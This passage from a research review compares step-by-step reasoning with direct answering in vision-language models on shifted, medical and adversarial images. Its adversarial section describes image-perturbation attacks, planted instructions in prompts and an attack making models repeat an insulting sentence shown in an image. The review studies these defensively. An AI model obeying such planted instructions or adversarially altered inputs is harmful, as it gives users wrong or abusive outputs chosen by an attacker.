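| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

Training on hard examples improved accuracy on familiar images as much as training on medium ones did, but it lowered accuracy on artistic images by 14 points. Hard examples also changed the weights more at each step, which may overwrite knowledge the model needs elsewhere. Even when only 5% of the training examples were hard, accuracy on ImageNet-R was 3.7 points lower than with none.

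Lu and colleagues then removed the hard examples from the full training set and compared SFT with GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over four shifted tests was 57.6% with ordinary SFT, 59.5% with GRPO and 60.4% with SFT on medium examples only. SFT on easy and medium examples did best, at 61.1%. (The paper gives this average as 62.1%, but its four scores average 61.1%.) Filtered SFT also took less than a third as long as GRPO. On familiar images, however, SFT on easy and medium examples scored 91.4%, compared with 93.7% for ordinary SFT.

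This supports part of the explanation. The benefit seems to come from avoiding hard examples rather than concentrating on medium ones, since adding the easy examples that GRPO ignores helped on average. Filtering didn't always match RL, however, as GRPO beat both filtered versions of SFT on LISA at both model sizes. Most of the experiments trained only a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 50.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 45.0% for SFT on medium examples.

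Filtering by difficulty can also improve training on traces. A separate experiment used 6,400 school science and mathematics questions, with traces written by the larger model GLM-4.5. Across six reasoning benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.3% after SFT on the medium-difficulty questions, 53.9% after SFT on all the questions, and 53.1% after GRPO. SFT on the model's own correct traces also excluded questions it could never solve, but averaged 53.2%. Filtering out hard questions was therefore not enough by itself, and GLM-4.5's better traces probably contributed to the gain.

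## Medical images

The images in the previous section mostly showed everyday objects, playing cards or simple shapes. Medical images differ from these in several ways. A CT scan is a grey slice through the body, and a microscope slide shows stained cells. The answers use words such as "urolithiasis" (stones in the urinary tract), which are rare in ordinary captions. The task may also be different, such as grading the damage to a retina rather than naming an object. However, general models have probably seen some medical images in pretraining.

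### One type of scan for training, eight for testing

In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B with GRPO on OmniMedVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about eight types of medical image. They trained a separate model on each type and tested it on all eight. They did this once with a reasoning trace and once with direct answers, using reward rules like those of Li, Zhong and colleagues.

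In the table, the scores for other types are averages over the seven models that had not trained on the type being tested.

| Type of image in the test | Trained on this type: thinking | Trained on this type: direct | Trained on another type: thinking | Trained on another type: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 98.3% | 99.5% | 61.7% | 68.3% |
| MRI | 99.3% | 99.7% | 67.7% | 70.8% |
| X-ray | 95.9% | 97.1% | 75.1% | 75.7% |
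| Ultrasound | 99.9% | 100.0% | 51.2% | 47.9% |
| Dermoscopy (magnified skin) | 95.1% | 98.0% | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| Fundus photography (retina) | 92.4% | 94.0% | 68.2% | 72.4% |
| Optical coherence tomography (OCT) | 99.2% | 100.0% | 68.1% | 73.2% |
| Microscopy | 93.5% | 98.6% | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| Average | 96.7% | 98.4% | 66.1% | 68.8% |

Direct answering scored higher on every familiar type and on seven of the eight unfamiliar ones. Its lead was 1.7 points on familiar types and 2.7 points on unfamiliar ones. Relative robustness was almost the same, at 68% with thinking and 70% without. Thinking mostly reduced the model's overall accuracy rather than its robustness, as it did with Li, Zhong and colleagues' natural images.

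Two pairings of training and test images account for much of the extra loss on unfamiliar image types. Models trained on MRI or OCT and tested on CT scored 16 to 17 points lower with thinking than with direct answering. Without these two pairings, direct answering would lead by an average of 2.2 points on unfamiliar types.

Ultrasound is the exception, but only when models are tested on it. Models trained on other image types did better on ultrasound with thinking in five of seven cases, but models trained on ultrasound did better without thinking on all seven other types. (The rows in each published table are headed "Test", but the caption and text make clear that they are the training types.) Lai and colleagues do not explain the exception. Ultrasound was also the hardest type to transfer to.

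A second experiment changed the type of question instead of the type of image. The models trained on one of five kinds of question, such as identifying anatomy or diagnosing a disease, and were tested on all five. Thinking averaged 95.3% on the familiar kind, below the 98.0% for direct answering. On the unfamiliar kinds, both averaged 69.5%. Lesion grading had the largest differences in both directions, but it had only about 420 test questions.

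Lai and colleagues suggest that without good medical traces to learn from, the model falls back on ways of reasoning learned from general data, which can produce false observations on scans. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training on expert traces or by counting errors in the model's own traces. It also does not easily explain why thinking did worse on images of the type used in training. Another possibility, which Li, Zhong and colleagues raised for natural images, is that a long text before the rewarded answer makes learning harder.

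The training algorithm mattered much more than the reasoning trace. Averaged over familiar and unfamiliar types, the same model scored 54.1% after SFT, 69.9% after RL with thinking and 72.5% after RL without it.

The experiment covers one small model, single images and multiple-choice questions, some of which need little medical skill. One example shows an abdominal CT scan with four possible answers: pneumonia, sinusitis, urolithiasis and osteoporosis. A model that recognises an abdomen can rule out the first two without finding anything wrong in the scan. The model's reasoning trace describes the abnormality as "not immediately clear" and then gives the right answer.

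RL may also have transferred so well between types of image because the questions were easy. In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to name the exact class of an image, such as an organ or a kind of tissue. Training on one type of image hardly changed its accuracy on another.

### Prompts and thinking modes without retraining

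Most users choose a prompt or switch thinking on rather than retrain a model. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five medical benchmarks with two prompts. One asked for a single word or phrase, and the other asked the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. The short-answer prompt gave higher accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. In the remaining one, the reasoning prompt led by less than 0.1 points.

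The average loss from reasoning ranged from 1.4 points for Grok 4 Fast to 14.3 points for Hulu-Med, a model built for medicine. Lingshu, the other medical model, lost 8.5 points, more than any of the general models. Medical models may have been trained on short answers to similar questions, so part of their loss could come from the unfamiliar prompt. But this does not explain all the losses, because the same reasoning prompt raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's accuracy on five general benchmarks and lowered it on all five medical ones.

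Asking for a short answer can by itself have a large effect. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, asked four small models yes-or-no questions about tumours, pneumonia and other diseases. Adding "Answer in one word" raised the share of correct responses from MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, from 36% to 68%, mainly because refusals and unclear answers fell from 38% to 1%. Without that instruction, a model can more easily hedge or recommend a doctor. The same is true of a reasoning prompt, so some of the losses that Wu and colleagues found may come from missing answers rather than wrong diagnoses.

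*Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks* (Müller-Franzes, Jutz and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on chest X-rays, endoscopy images, photographs of newborns with possible jaundice, and images of colon tissue and retinas. Each model had to answer in JSON, and in the reasoning condition it had to explain its choices first. In that condition, Phi-4 stopped producing valid JSON, so its accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset.

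Reasoning significantly improved scores for five of the 25 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered them for most of the others. The gains came where models scored poorly when answering directly. When asked whether colon tissue contained a tumour, a yes-or-no question, Mistral 3.1 and Llama 3.2 scored only 30% and 35% directly, and both improved with reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69% directly and got worse. Similarly, in endoscopy, the two models that improved had started at 54% and 66%, while Qwen2.5-VL fell from 84%. Reasoning may have stopped the models from repeating the same wrong answer without making them good at reading the images. In one example, it helped Mistral 3.1 find a polyp it had missed, but the model then also labelled the polyp a tumour.

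A thinking switch avoids some of these problems because the instructions stay the same. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*, used the switch in two models, ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Seed1.5-VL, direct → thinking | Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct → thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 75.9% → 76.0% | 72.1% → 72.9% |
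| Open questions | 51.5% → 51.6% | 46.7% → 46.2% |
| Share of medical concepts named | 46.3% → 47.4% | 46.6% → 47.6% |
| Caption quality, as scored by a language model | 36.5 → 37.8 | 34.7 → 37.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference on the questions and helped a little with captions. Hong and colleagues conclude that its advantage appears on more complex tasks. The evidence for this is thin, because the largest gain is 2.4 points and the language model that scored the captions agreed with human experts only 70% of the time.

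Thinking also made the answers less consistent. Hong and colleagues asked each yes-or-no question three times. Gemini gave the same answer every time for 87% of questions without thinking and 78% with it, although its overall accuracy was slightly higher with thinking. For Seed1.5-VL, the figure fell from 92.5% to 91.7%.

Larger losses in thinking mode can come from a token limit. In *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026), a benchmark for explaining medical images to patients, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 61.5 without thinking and 47.7 with it. Each response was limited to 1,024 tokens, and the reasoning trace often used them all before the explanation began.

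### Helping the model to see

Wu and colleagues attribute the harm from reasoning to a "medical perception bottleneck". Signs of disease are often faint and specialised, so a model is more likely to misread a scan and then reason from that mistake.

To test this, the researchers helped the models perceive the radiology images in SLAKE, a question-answering dataset that marks the relevant regions with boxes. They added the coordinates of these boxes, a stronger model's description of the image, or both to the prompt.

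| Model | Prompt | No help | Box | Description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | Direct | 74.0% | 78.3% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | Reasoning | 68.7% | 75.7% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | Direct | 82.0% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| Lingshu-7B | Reasoning | 75.8% | 82.8% | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | Direct | 87.4% | 87.3% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | Reasoning | 63.2% | 72.3% | 71.8% | 77.9% |

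Help with perception raised accuracy more with the reasoning prompt than with the direct one. When the only help was a box around the relevant region, the gap between the prompts shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6 for InternVL3 and from 6.2 to 1.3 for Lingshu. The box marks where to look without identifying what is there, so this is good evidence that failing to find the right region causes part of the harm from reasoning.

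With both kinds of help, reasoning caught up with direct answering in InternVL3, Lingshu and Qwen3-VL-8B. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning recovers its advantage, but it led by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Better perception stopped reasoning from doing harm in these models but gave it no real advantage, perhaps because many SLAKE questions need little inference once the model has found the right region. In Hulu-Med, reasoning stayed more than 10 points behind even with both, so poor perception is probably not the model's only problem.

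As Wu and colleagues blurred images from OmniMedVQA more heavily, accuracy fell faster with reasoning than with direct answering in both models they tested. It also fell further when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. Direct answering was therefore more robust by the usual measures. But a model that still answers correctly without an image is relying on its language prior. The researchers call this "pseudo-robustness", and it could be dangerous in a clinic. A model that reasons may be more likely to detect that it has no usable image, though benchmark accuracy does not measure this.

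### Poor perception or missing knowledge?

*ClinHallu* (2026), a benchmark that traces models' errors on scans to their source, gives an example in which a model answers "abscess" when the right answer is "fat". The model may have misread the image, recalled a medical fact incorrectly or drawn the wrong conclusion from correct facts.

Missing knowledge is a serious alternative to Wu and colleagues' explanation. Their expert descriptions do not rule it out, because a good description also supplies medical terms and points out the important findings.

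Jeddi and colleagues tested a model's vision encoder separately from the full model. They froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output to see whether the classes could be told apart. They then asked the full model to choose the class from a list.

| Image set | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: classifier | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: model's answer | After medical SFT: classifier | After medical SFT: model's answer |
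|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 96.2% | 13.2% | 96.2% | 76.0% |
| Colon tissue | 89.1% | 26.5% | 93.4% | 64.5% |
| OCT scans of the retina | 84.3% | 32.6% | 91.1% | 82.8% |
| Organs on CT | 85.3% | 14.4% | 89.0% | 18.7% |
| Photographs of the retina | 44.0% | 20.2% | 52.0% | 22.2% |

The blood cells are the clearest case. The encoder's output separated the cell types almost perfectly before any medical training, yet the model's answers were no better than chance. Medical SFT (in a model called OctoMed) raised their accuracy to 76% without improving the encoder's score. The original model seems to have lacked the link between a cell's appearance and its name. The prompt already required a reasoning trace, so reasoning did not make up for this gap.

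On photographs of the retina, by contrast, even the classifier did poorly, so the encoder itself may not capture the small signs of disease. But a specialised image classifier also reached only 57.8%, which suggests that the task is hard at this low resolution.

McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar mixture of causes when they had the models describe each image freely and GPT-5.1 diagnose from the description alone. For Gemma 3 on skin cancer, this raised the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) by 23 points. Gemma had therefore detected useful signs but failed to turn them into a correct diagnosis. On breast tissue, the diagnoses stayed close to chance, and the descriptions apparently contained little that GPT-5.1 could use.

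The jaundice photographs show that an image can interfere with a model's use of what it knows. The dataset also gives each baby's blood level of bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, and this number alone separates the babies who needed treatment from the others. Müller-Franzes and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL was almost always right when it had only the number, but was less accurate when it also had the photograph.

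Perception and knowledge are hard to separate completely, because describing a scan requires both. The distinction still matters because step-by-step reasoning can help a model recall and combine medical facts, but cannot supply a name the model never learned.

### Diagnoses that take several steps

Thinking does help with harder cases. In *Medical thinking with multiple images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 720 cases from a radiology teaching collection. Each case has a short patient history, about eight images on average and five possible diagnoses. They removed cases that text-only models could solve from the history. A model has to find the abnormality in each image, combine the findings and rule out similar diseases.

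Thinking raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 49.9% to 54.9%, GPT-5 mini's from 33.2% to 39.7% and GPT-5 nano's from 24.4% to 30.8%. It helped less when the researchers hid some of the images, as one would expect if a reasoning trace helps a model combine evidence from several images.

But reading the images remained the larger problem. Expert summaries raised accuracy by 41.5 to 50.5 points in four models, and nearly doubled GPT-5's score. These summaries include an expert's judgement of which findings matter, so they provide some medical knowledge as well as better perception. When the models first wrote their own summaries and used them to answer, all four did worse than with no summary, GPT-5 by at least 7 points, so a summary evidently helps only if it is accurate.

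Yao and colleagues also used GPT-5 to find the wrong steps in the models' explanations and label their causes. Of the wrong steps that were critical to the diagnosis, 69% involved misreading an image, 39% faulty reasoning and 33% wrong medical knowledge (a step could have several causes). Two medical experts who checked 50 cases also found that image errors were the most common. This supports the perception explanation, though knowledge errors were also common.

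*Sage-Med* (2026), a much broader evaluation from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, found the same division between tasks. In all four pairs of Qwen3-VL models, the Thinking version did better than the Instruct version on medical reasoning and on questions requiring college-level knowledge. It did worse on general tests of reading medical images and on tests covering only one type of image or part of the body.

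A wider comparison of eight reasoning and 21 non-reasoning models found a similar pattern. The reasoning models led by 16.0 points on knowledge-intensive questions and 9.6 points on medical reasoning, but by only 0.5 points on average across 22 perception benchmarks. They were 3 points behind on a test with several images per question, so having more images doesn't by itself make reasoning useful. The matched pairs are better evidence, because the two groups here contain different models and only the reasoning group includes the very strong GPT-6.2 Sol.

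Thinking can sometimes help with recognition too. In *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, Ozden, Colak and colleagues asked chatbots to name anatomical structures in radiographic images. Thinking mode raised ChatGPT-5 Plus's accuracy from 60.7% to 77.6%, but the gains were smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.7% to 85.7%) and SuperGrok 4 (47.4% to 49.5%). ChatGPT's two modes may use different models, so its large gain may not come from the reasoning alone.

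Larger models do not always gain more from thinking. In Yao and colleagues' test, the benefit grew with size among Qwen3.5 models above 2 billion parameters, while the 0.8-billion-parameter model could do much worse with thinking because it kept repeating its misreadings. Qwen3-VL models showed small and unstable gains at every size. *MedReason-R1* (2025) reports that, on questions about CT scans, thinking raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 13.7% to 25.4% at 32 billion parameters and from 16.3% to 21.4% at 72 billion, but lowered it from 23.9% to 22.4% at 7 billion. Without thinking, the two larger models scored below the smallest one, so thinking may only have fixed a problem with their direct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for these questions scored about 52% with or without thinking.

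## Adversarial images and extra inference compute

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. The change is often too small for a person to notice, but VLMs are highly vulnerable to such images, according to *T-VSS* (2026), a paper on defending against them. Attackers usually keep within a limit ε on how far any colour value in the image may move:

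max |altered value − original value| ≤ ε

With ε = 16/255, each value can change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

An adversarial change to an image is formally a covariate shift, because the correct answer stays the same. It is an extreme one because the attacker searches all the changes within the limit for one that does the most damage to the model, whereas fog is the same for every model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters the image to mislead other models, and the image often misleads the target too.

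In an early test, *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that three older open models kept more of their correct answers under attack when they reasoned step by step. The benefit was limited, and much of it disappeared when the attack also made the models skip their reasoning. The comparison was also biased towards reasoning, because it used only questions that each model had answered correctly with a reasoning trace. Without a trace, the models scored between 35% and 92% on these questions even before the attack.

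### Attacks through text and through images

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), made the first strong case that a model can become more robust by using more inference compute, the computation it uses while answering. The researchers had the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against attacks. In one group of tests, the models had to solve mathematics problems and ignore a marked block of text that contained misleading instructions. As the models used more compute, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero.

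Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller, text-only open models, but only under certain conditions. When the prompt explicitly told QwQ-32B to ignore planted instructions, raising the limit on its reasoning trace from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share it ignored from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests, where the rules are less clear, hardly changed.

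The benefit also depends on the attacker not seeing the trace. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues judged the traces instead of the final answers, more reasoning made the models less robust. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of traces that stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%. If every token has a chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a trace of L tokens does so at least once is

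1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.01%, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The problem matters less for naming an object in a picture, where only the final answer counts.

For images, Zaremba and colleagues used o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts pictures. It had to choose the right label for each picture in three sets:

- The hard natural photographs in ImageNet-A.
- Attack-Bard, 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to mislead Google's Bard chatbot, with ε = 16/255.
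- The original versions of the Attack-Bard pictures.

More compute generally raised accuracy on all three. But *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks' success rate on the altered pictures fell only from 46% to 39% and then levelled off. The attack was not even particularly strong, since nobody had designed these pictures to mislead o1-v.

Some of the seven-point improvement may come from the model getting better at naming objects in general, which would make it look more robust because any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. Accuracy did rise on the unaltered pictures. The experiment also tested only one early reasoning model, and newer ones may do better.

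Unusually long reasoning did not help either. At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often when the reasoning trace was among the longest 5% than when it was of median length. These results come mainly from text attacks. Harder cases may have caused both the long traces and the errors, as with inverse scaling on ordinary pictures.

### The role of familiar components

McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) to explain the weak effect on images. Under this hypothesis, extra compute protects a model more when its training data better reflect the components of the altered input.

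A model that has learned to follow instructions and, separately, to recognise objects in slightly altered images may be able to follow an instruction about an altered image, even if its training never combined the two. McDonald and colleagues call this compositional generalization. A model that has never seen altered images lacks the second skill, so more reasoning helps it little.

The usual way to supply the missing component is adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered images. The hypothesis predicts more than higher robustness after such training. For each model, let

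G = robustness with more compute − robustness with less compute

G should be larger for models that are already more robust. McDonald and colleagues describe this as the rich getting richer.

They tested the prediction on three models in the style of LLaVA, an older open VLM. LLaVA-1.5 had no adversarial training. The image encoder in FARE-LLaVA-1.5 had light adversarial training, with ε = 2/255. Delta2LLaVA-1.5 had adversarial training throughout, with ε = 8/255, both when its encoder learned to match images with text and when the full model learned to follow instructions. Under attack, the three models' average scores on four captioning and question-answering tests were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, respectively.

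### Repeated reminders and smaller changes

McDonald and colleagues asked about the colour, shape or texture of an object in four images. The first way of adding compute was to add a reminder to the prompt up to five times, which involved no reasoning. A white-box attacker then altered the image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The table shows the average number of steps this took, so a higher number means a more robust model.

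| Model | Large changes (ε = 64/255), no reminder → five | Smaller changes (ε = 16/255), no reminder → five |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.2 → 7.4 | 5.7 → 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 18.8 → 27.2 |
| Delta2LLaVA-1.5 | 25.4 → 63.2 | No success in 100 steps |

With large changes, the reminders helped the most robust model by far the most. With smaller changes, which are closer to those in FARE-LLaVA's training, the reminders added 8.4 steps to FARE-LLaVA's total, compared with 2.5 with large changes. McDonald and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis. However, the two gains are proportionally similar (45% and 37%), and the averages for smaller changes have standard errors of about 7 steps.

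A second version of the experiment, with slightly different wording, gives the hypothesis mixed support. Delta2LLaVA, the most robust model, again gained far more than the others under large changes, going from 13.8 steps to 61.1. But LLaVA-1.5 gained 3.3 steps and the more robust FARE-LLaVA only 0.9, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The clear result is therefore that Delta2LLaVA gained more than the other two models, not that gains rise steadily with robustness.

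The reminders could also give away the answer. In the published example about colour, the prompt instructs the model to trust the text over the image if they conflict, and the repeated sentence describes a red soccer ball in the grass. The test therefore measures how well correct text can outweigh a misleading image. A reasoning trace is different because the model has to write it from what it sees. Replacing the reminder with random words gave Delta2LLaVA a smaller and less consistent benefit, so the content of the extra text matters.

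In another experiment, an attacker tried to make the models repeat an insulting sentence printed on an image. An instruction to ignore text in the image made Delta2LLaVA much harder to attack when the researchers had begun the model's response with a correct description of the image, but added no robustness without that description. The instruction had little effect on FARE-LLaVA and made LLaVA-1.5 easier to attack.

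### Written reasoning on altered pictures

McDonald and colleagues then returned to Attack-Bard and compared direct answers with answers to a prompt that asked for a detailed description of the image first. Describing the image before answering is much closer to ordinary reasoning. They also included two much larger models without adversarial training. The relative robustness figures below are calculated from their accuracies.

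| Model | Original pictures, direct → reasoning | Altered pictures, direct → reasoning | Relative robustness, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% | 55% → 54% |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 91% → 92% |
| Delta2LLaVA-1.5 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% | 100% → 101% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% | 43% → 40% |
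| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% | 23% → 27% |

(The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000, so their accuracies are not directly comparable.)

As the hypothesis predicts, reasoning helped the two models with adversarial training as much on altered pictures as on the originals, while LLaVA-1.5 gained 12.5 points on the originals but only 6.5 on the altered ones.

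Reasoning hardly changed the relative robustness of the three LLaVA models. Adversarial training raised relative robustness from 55% to over 90%, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. On altered images, FARE-LLaVA without reasoning was more accurate than LLaVA-1.5 with reasoning (56.0% versus 44.5%).

The difference in gains is also less certain than McDonald and colleagues suggest. They report that only the models with adversarial training improved significantly on altered pictures, but they used a strict threshold of p < 0.01. LLaVA-1.5 had a p-value of 0.042, so it would have passed the more common threshold of 0.05. Its gain was 13 pictures out of 200, compared with 19 for FARE-LLaVA and 22 for Delta2LLaVA. McDonald and colleagues do not report a test of whether these gains differ.

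Large size alone was not enough for a significant gain from reasoning. Llama got one more picture right out of 200, and Qwen got ten more, just missing the strict significance threshold (p = 0.013). The study can't rule out an effect of size, because it has no large model with adversarial training and no smaller Llama or Qwen model on the same test. A large robust model might gain more from reasoning than a small robust one.

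### Making the image encoder robust

All five of these models reasoned only because they were prompted to. McDonald and colleagues tested a model trained to reason with RL, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, before and after making its image encoder more robust. They fine-tuned the encoder to produce nearly the same vectors for an altered image as for the original, with ε = 4/255. This fine-tuning needs no labels and leaves the language model unchanged, so comparing the two versions isolates the encoder's effect better than comparing the LLaVA models does.

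McDonald and colleagues then controlled the length of the reasoning with budget forcing. If the model reaches a set number of tokens, the program stops the reasoning and makes the model answer. If the model tries to finish early, the program adds "Wait" to make it continue. They published the accuracy at each budget only as curves. In their main comparison on Attack-Bard, the original model gained little from longer reasoning, while the version with the robust encoder gained much more as its reasoning grew to thousands of tokens.

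A picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, shows how the encoder could make the difference. In a trace of 2,048 tokens from the model with the robust encoder, the snout is mentioned 28 times. The original model's trace has four mentions and the conclusion that the snout is absent, and its answer is wrong. This is a single chosen example, but the error resembles those in earlier sections, where a misreading at the start spoiled the reasoning that followed.

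Results were less consistent in a harder version of the test, where the model had to choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels instead of only those in Attack-Bard and could reason for up to 64,000 tokens. The original model improved up to about 8,000 tokens and then mostly levelled off. The versions with robust encoders gave more uneven results, and McDonald and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have damaged some of their other abilities. Their main comparison uses a version saved after 9,000 of the 16,000 fine-tuning steps. The benefit of combining a robust encoder with long reasoning may therefore depend on how much fine-tuning the encoder receives and how many labels the model must consider.

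The clearest evidence that the encoder limits reasoning comes from an experiment that split the work between two models. McDonald and colleagues had each LLaVA model describe the altered pictures, then gave only the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose a label with low or high reasoning effort. More reasoning did not raise accuracy when the descriptions came from LLaVA-1.5. For example, LLaVA-1.5 described one picture of a water bird as a person swimming, and Claude could not recover the bird from that description however much it reasoned. With descriptions from a robust model, Claude did better at low effort than o1-v did with its maximum compute.

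### Prediction or redescription

The InternVL results could have contradicted the hypothesis by showing that a robust encoder raised accuracy equally at every reasoning budget. But a simpler explanation, that reasoning cannot use evidence the encoder has lost, predicts much the same pattern whether or not the model combines familiar components.

The two-factor illustration, with reading r and inference s, makes this precise. Suppose an attack lowers only r, and reasoning multiplies s by 1.17 in every model. The gain from reasoning is then 17% of the starting accuracy:

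| Model | Direct accuracy on altered pictures | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.0% | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0% | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Delta2LLaVA-1.5 | 62.0% | 10.5 points | 11.0 points |

The multiplier of 1.17 was chosen to fit these results, but the same value fits all three models. The rich-get-richer pattern appears in percentage points on this test simply because the same proportional gain adds more points to a model that starts higher. The hypothesis leaves open whether to measure gains in percentage points, proportions or the attacker's steps, and that choice can determine whether a result supports it.

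It also gives no independent measure of how well training data reflect an image's components. McDonald and colleagues infer this from a model's adversarial training and how much the image was altered. If extra compute failed to help some robust model, they could say the components were still too unfamiliar. A stronger test would first measure the distance between altered and ordinary images in the encoder's vectors, then use that distance to predict the gain from reasoning. Another would train the encoder on one kind of alteration and test it on a very different kind.

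### From attacks to natural shifts

The general idea fits much of the evidence on natural shifts. Written positions helped in FrozenLake when the model received the map as text it could read, and in Med-R1, reasoning usually did not help on unfamiliar types of scan. But the hypothesis predicts only that reasoning will help less on unfamiliar inputs, whereas in Med-R1 reasoning usually lowered accuracy, even on familiar types of scan.

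The more specific remedy, a robust encoder, may not carry over as well to distracting objects. It learns to ignore small changes to pixels, which helps against attacks and perhaps against some kinds of noise, but it would still register a clearly visible object. Bae and colleagues found that the harm depended on what the distracting object was, and was worst when the object usually appears with a different class from the one in the picture.

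The OpenAI study also did not show that resistance to attacks and resistance to natural shifts have the same cause. Extra compute raised o1-v's accuracy on the natural photographs in ImageNet-A, but it also raised accuracy on the ordinary pictures. In all these image tests, the model had to name an object or identify a simple property of it, so the tests provide little evidence about shifts that change the task.

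Robust encoders can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. On the original Attack-Bard pictures, the two LLaVA models with adversarial training scored about 8 points below LLaVA-1.5 when answering directly, and 9.5 to 11 points below with reasoning. McDonald and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial training mainly for systems where security matters. It could have a further drawback for medical scans, where the sign of a disease may be a faint change in a few pixels.

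## Deciding when to reason and tying the reasoning to the image

A robust image encoder gives a model better evidence to reason from. Other methods keep the encoder unchanged and alter the reasoning, either by referring back to the image between steps or by skipping the reasoning when it doesn't help. Researchers have tested most of these methods only on ordinary benchmarks, so the gains may not carry over to unfamiliar images.

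### Where thinking helps on ordinary questions

*When to Think and When to Look* (Bi, Bellos and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with and without thinking on the validation set of MMMU, a university-level exam benchmark. The models were InternVL3.5 at 4 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL at 4, 8 and 32 billion. Only the InternVL3.5 comparisons used the same weights with and without thinking. Each of the ten variants answered every question ten times. The token limits were generous, at 16,384 for direct answers and 32,768 for thinking.

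Thinking raised overall accuracy at every size, and the smaller models gained the most. With thinking, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL could match the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 when the latter answered directly.

Thinking helped most in subjects that require calculation or several steps of inference, such as physics, mathematics, engineering and parts of finance. It had no consistent benefit in literature, history, art, music, sociology or psychology, where direct answering was often as good or better. InternVL3.5-8B also got worse with thinking in some science and business subjects. These results are rough because MMMU's validation set has only 30 questions per subject. They are also standardized scores, which show how the variants rank but not how many points thinking added.

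Much of the extra text was wasted. On easy questions, thinking roughly doubled the smaller models' median response length for little gain, and wrong answers often had traces as long as those for right answers. On one question, the 32-billion-parameter Thinking model failed all ten times, while the Instruct version gave the right answer in a single token.

### Sending the model back to the image

Bi and colleagues then designed uncertainty-guided lookback, which needs no extra training. To prepare it, they measured how predictable each word of a reasoning trace was when the model had the real image, random noise or no image at all. For a single word, perplexity is one divided by the word's probability:

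PPL = 1 / P(word | question, image, trace so far)

Δ_content = PPL with the real image − PPL with noise

Δ_presence = PPL with noise − PPL with no image

If a word has a probability of 0.5 with the real image and 0.1 with noise, its perplexity is 2 with the image and 10 with noise, so Δ_content is −8, which means the word depends strongly on what the image shows. If Δ_content is near zero but Δ_presence is large, the model is reacting to the presence of an image and not to its content.

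Bi and colleagues collected phrases that often occur at this second kind of position, and added expressions of doubt such as "hmm" and "wait". These are the pause phrases. They also collected phrases from correct traces where the real image helped most, which became the lookback phrases. When the model answers a new question, the method works as follows:

1. After each new token, a program checks whether the last few words match a pause phrase.
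2. If they do, the program inserts a lookback phrase such as "Looking back at the image". It doesn't do this if it inserted one very recently or if the model has already started its final answer.
3. The model continues its trace from the inserted phrase.
4. In an optional version, the model writes several short continuations, and the program keeps the one whose words depend most on the real image.

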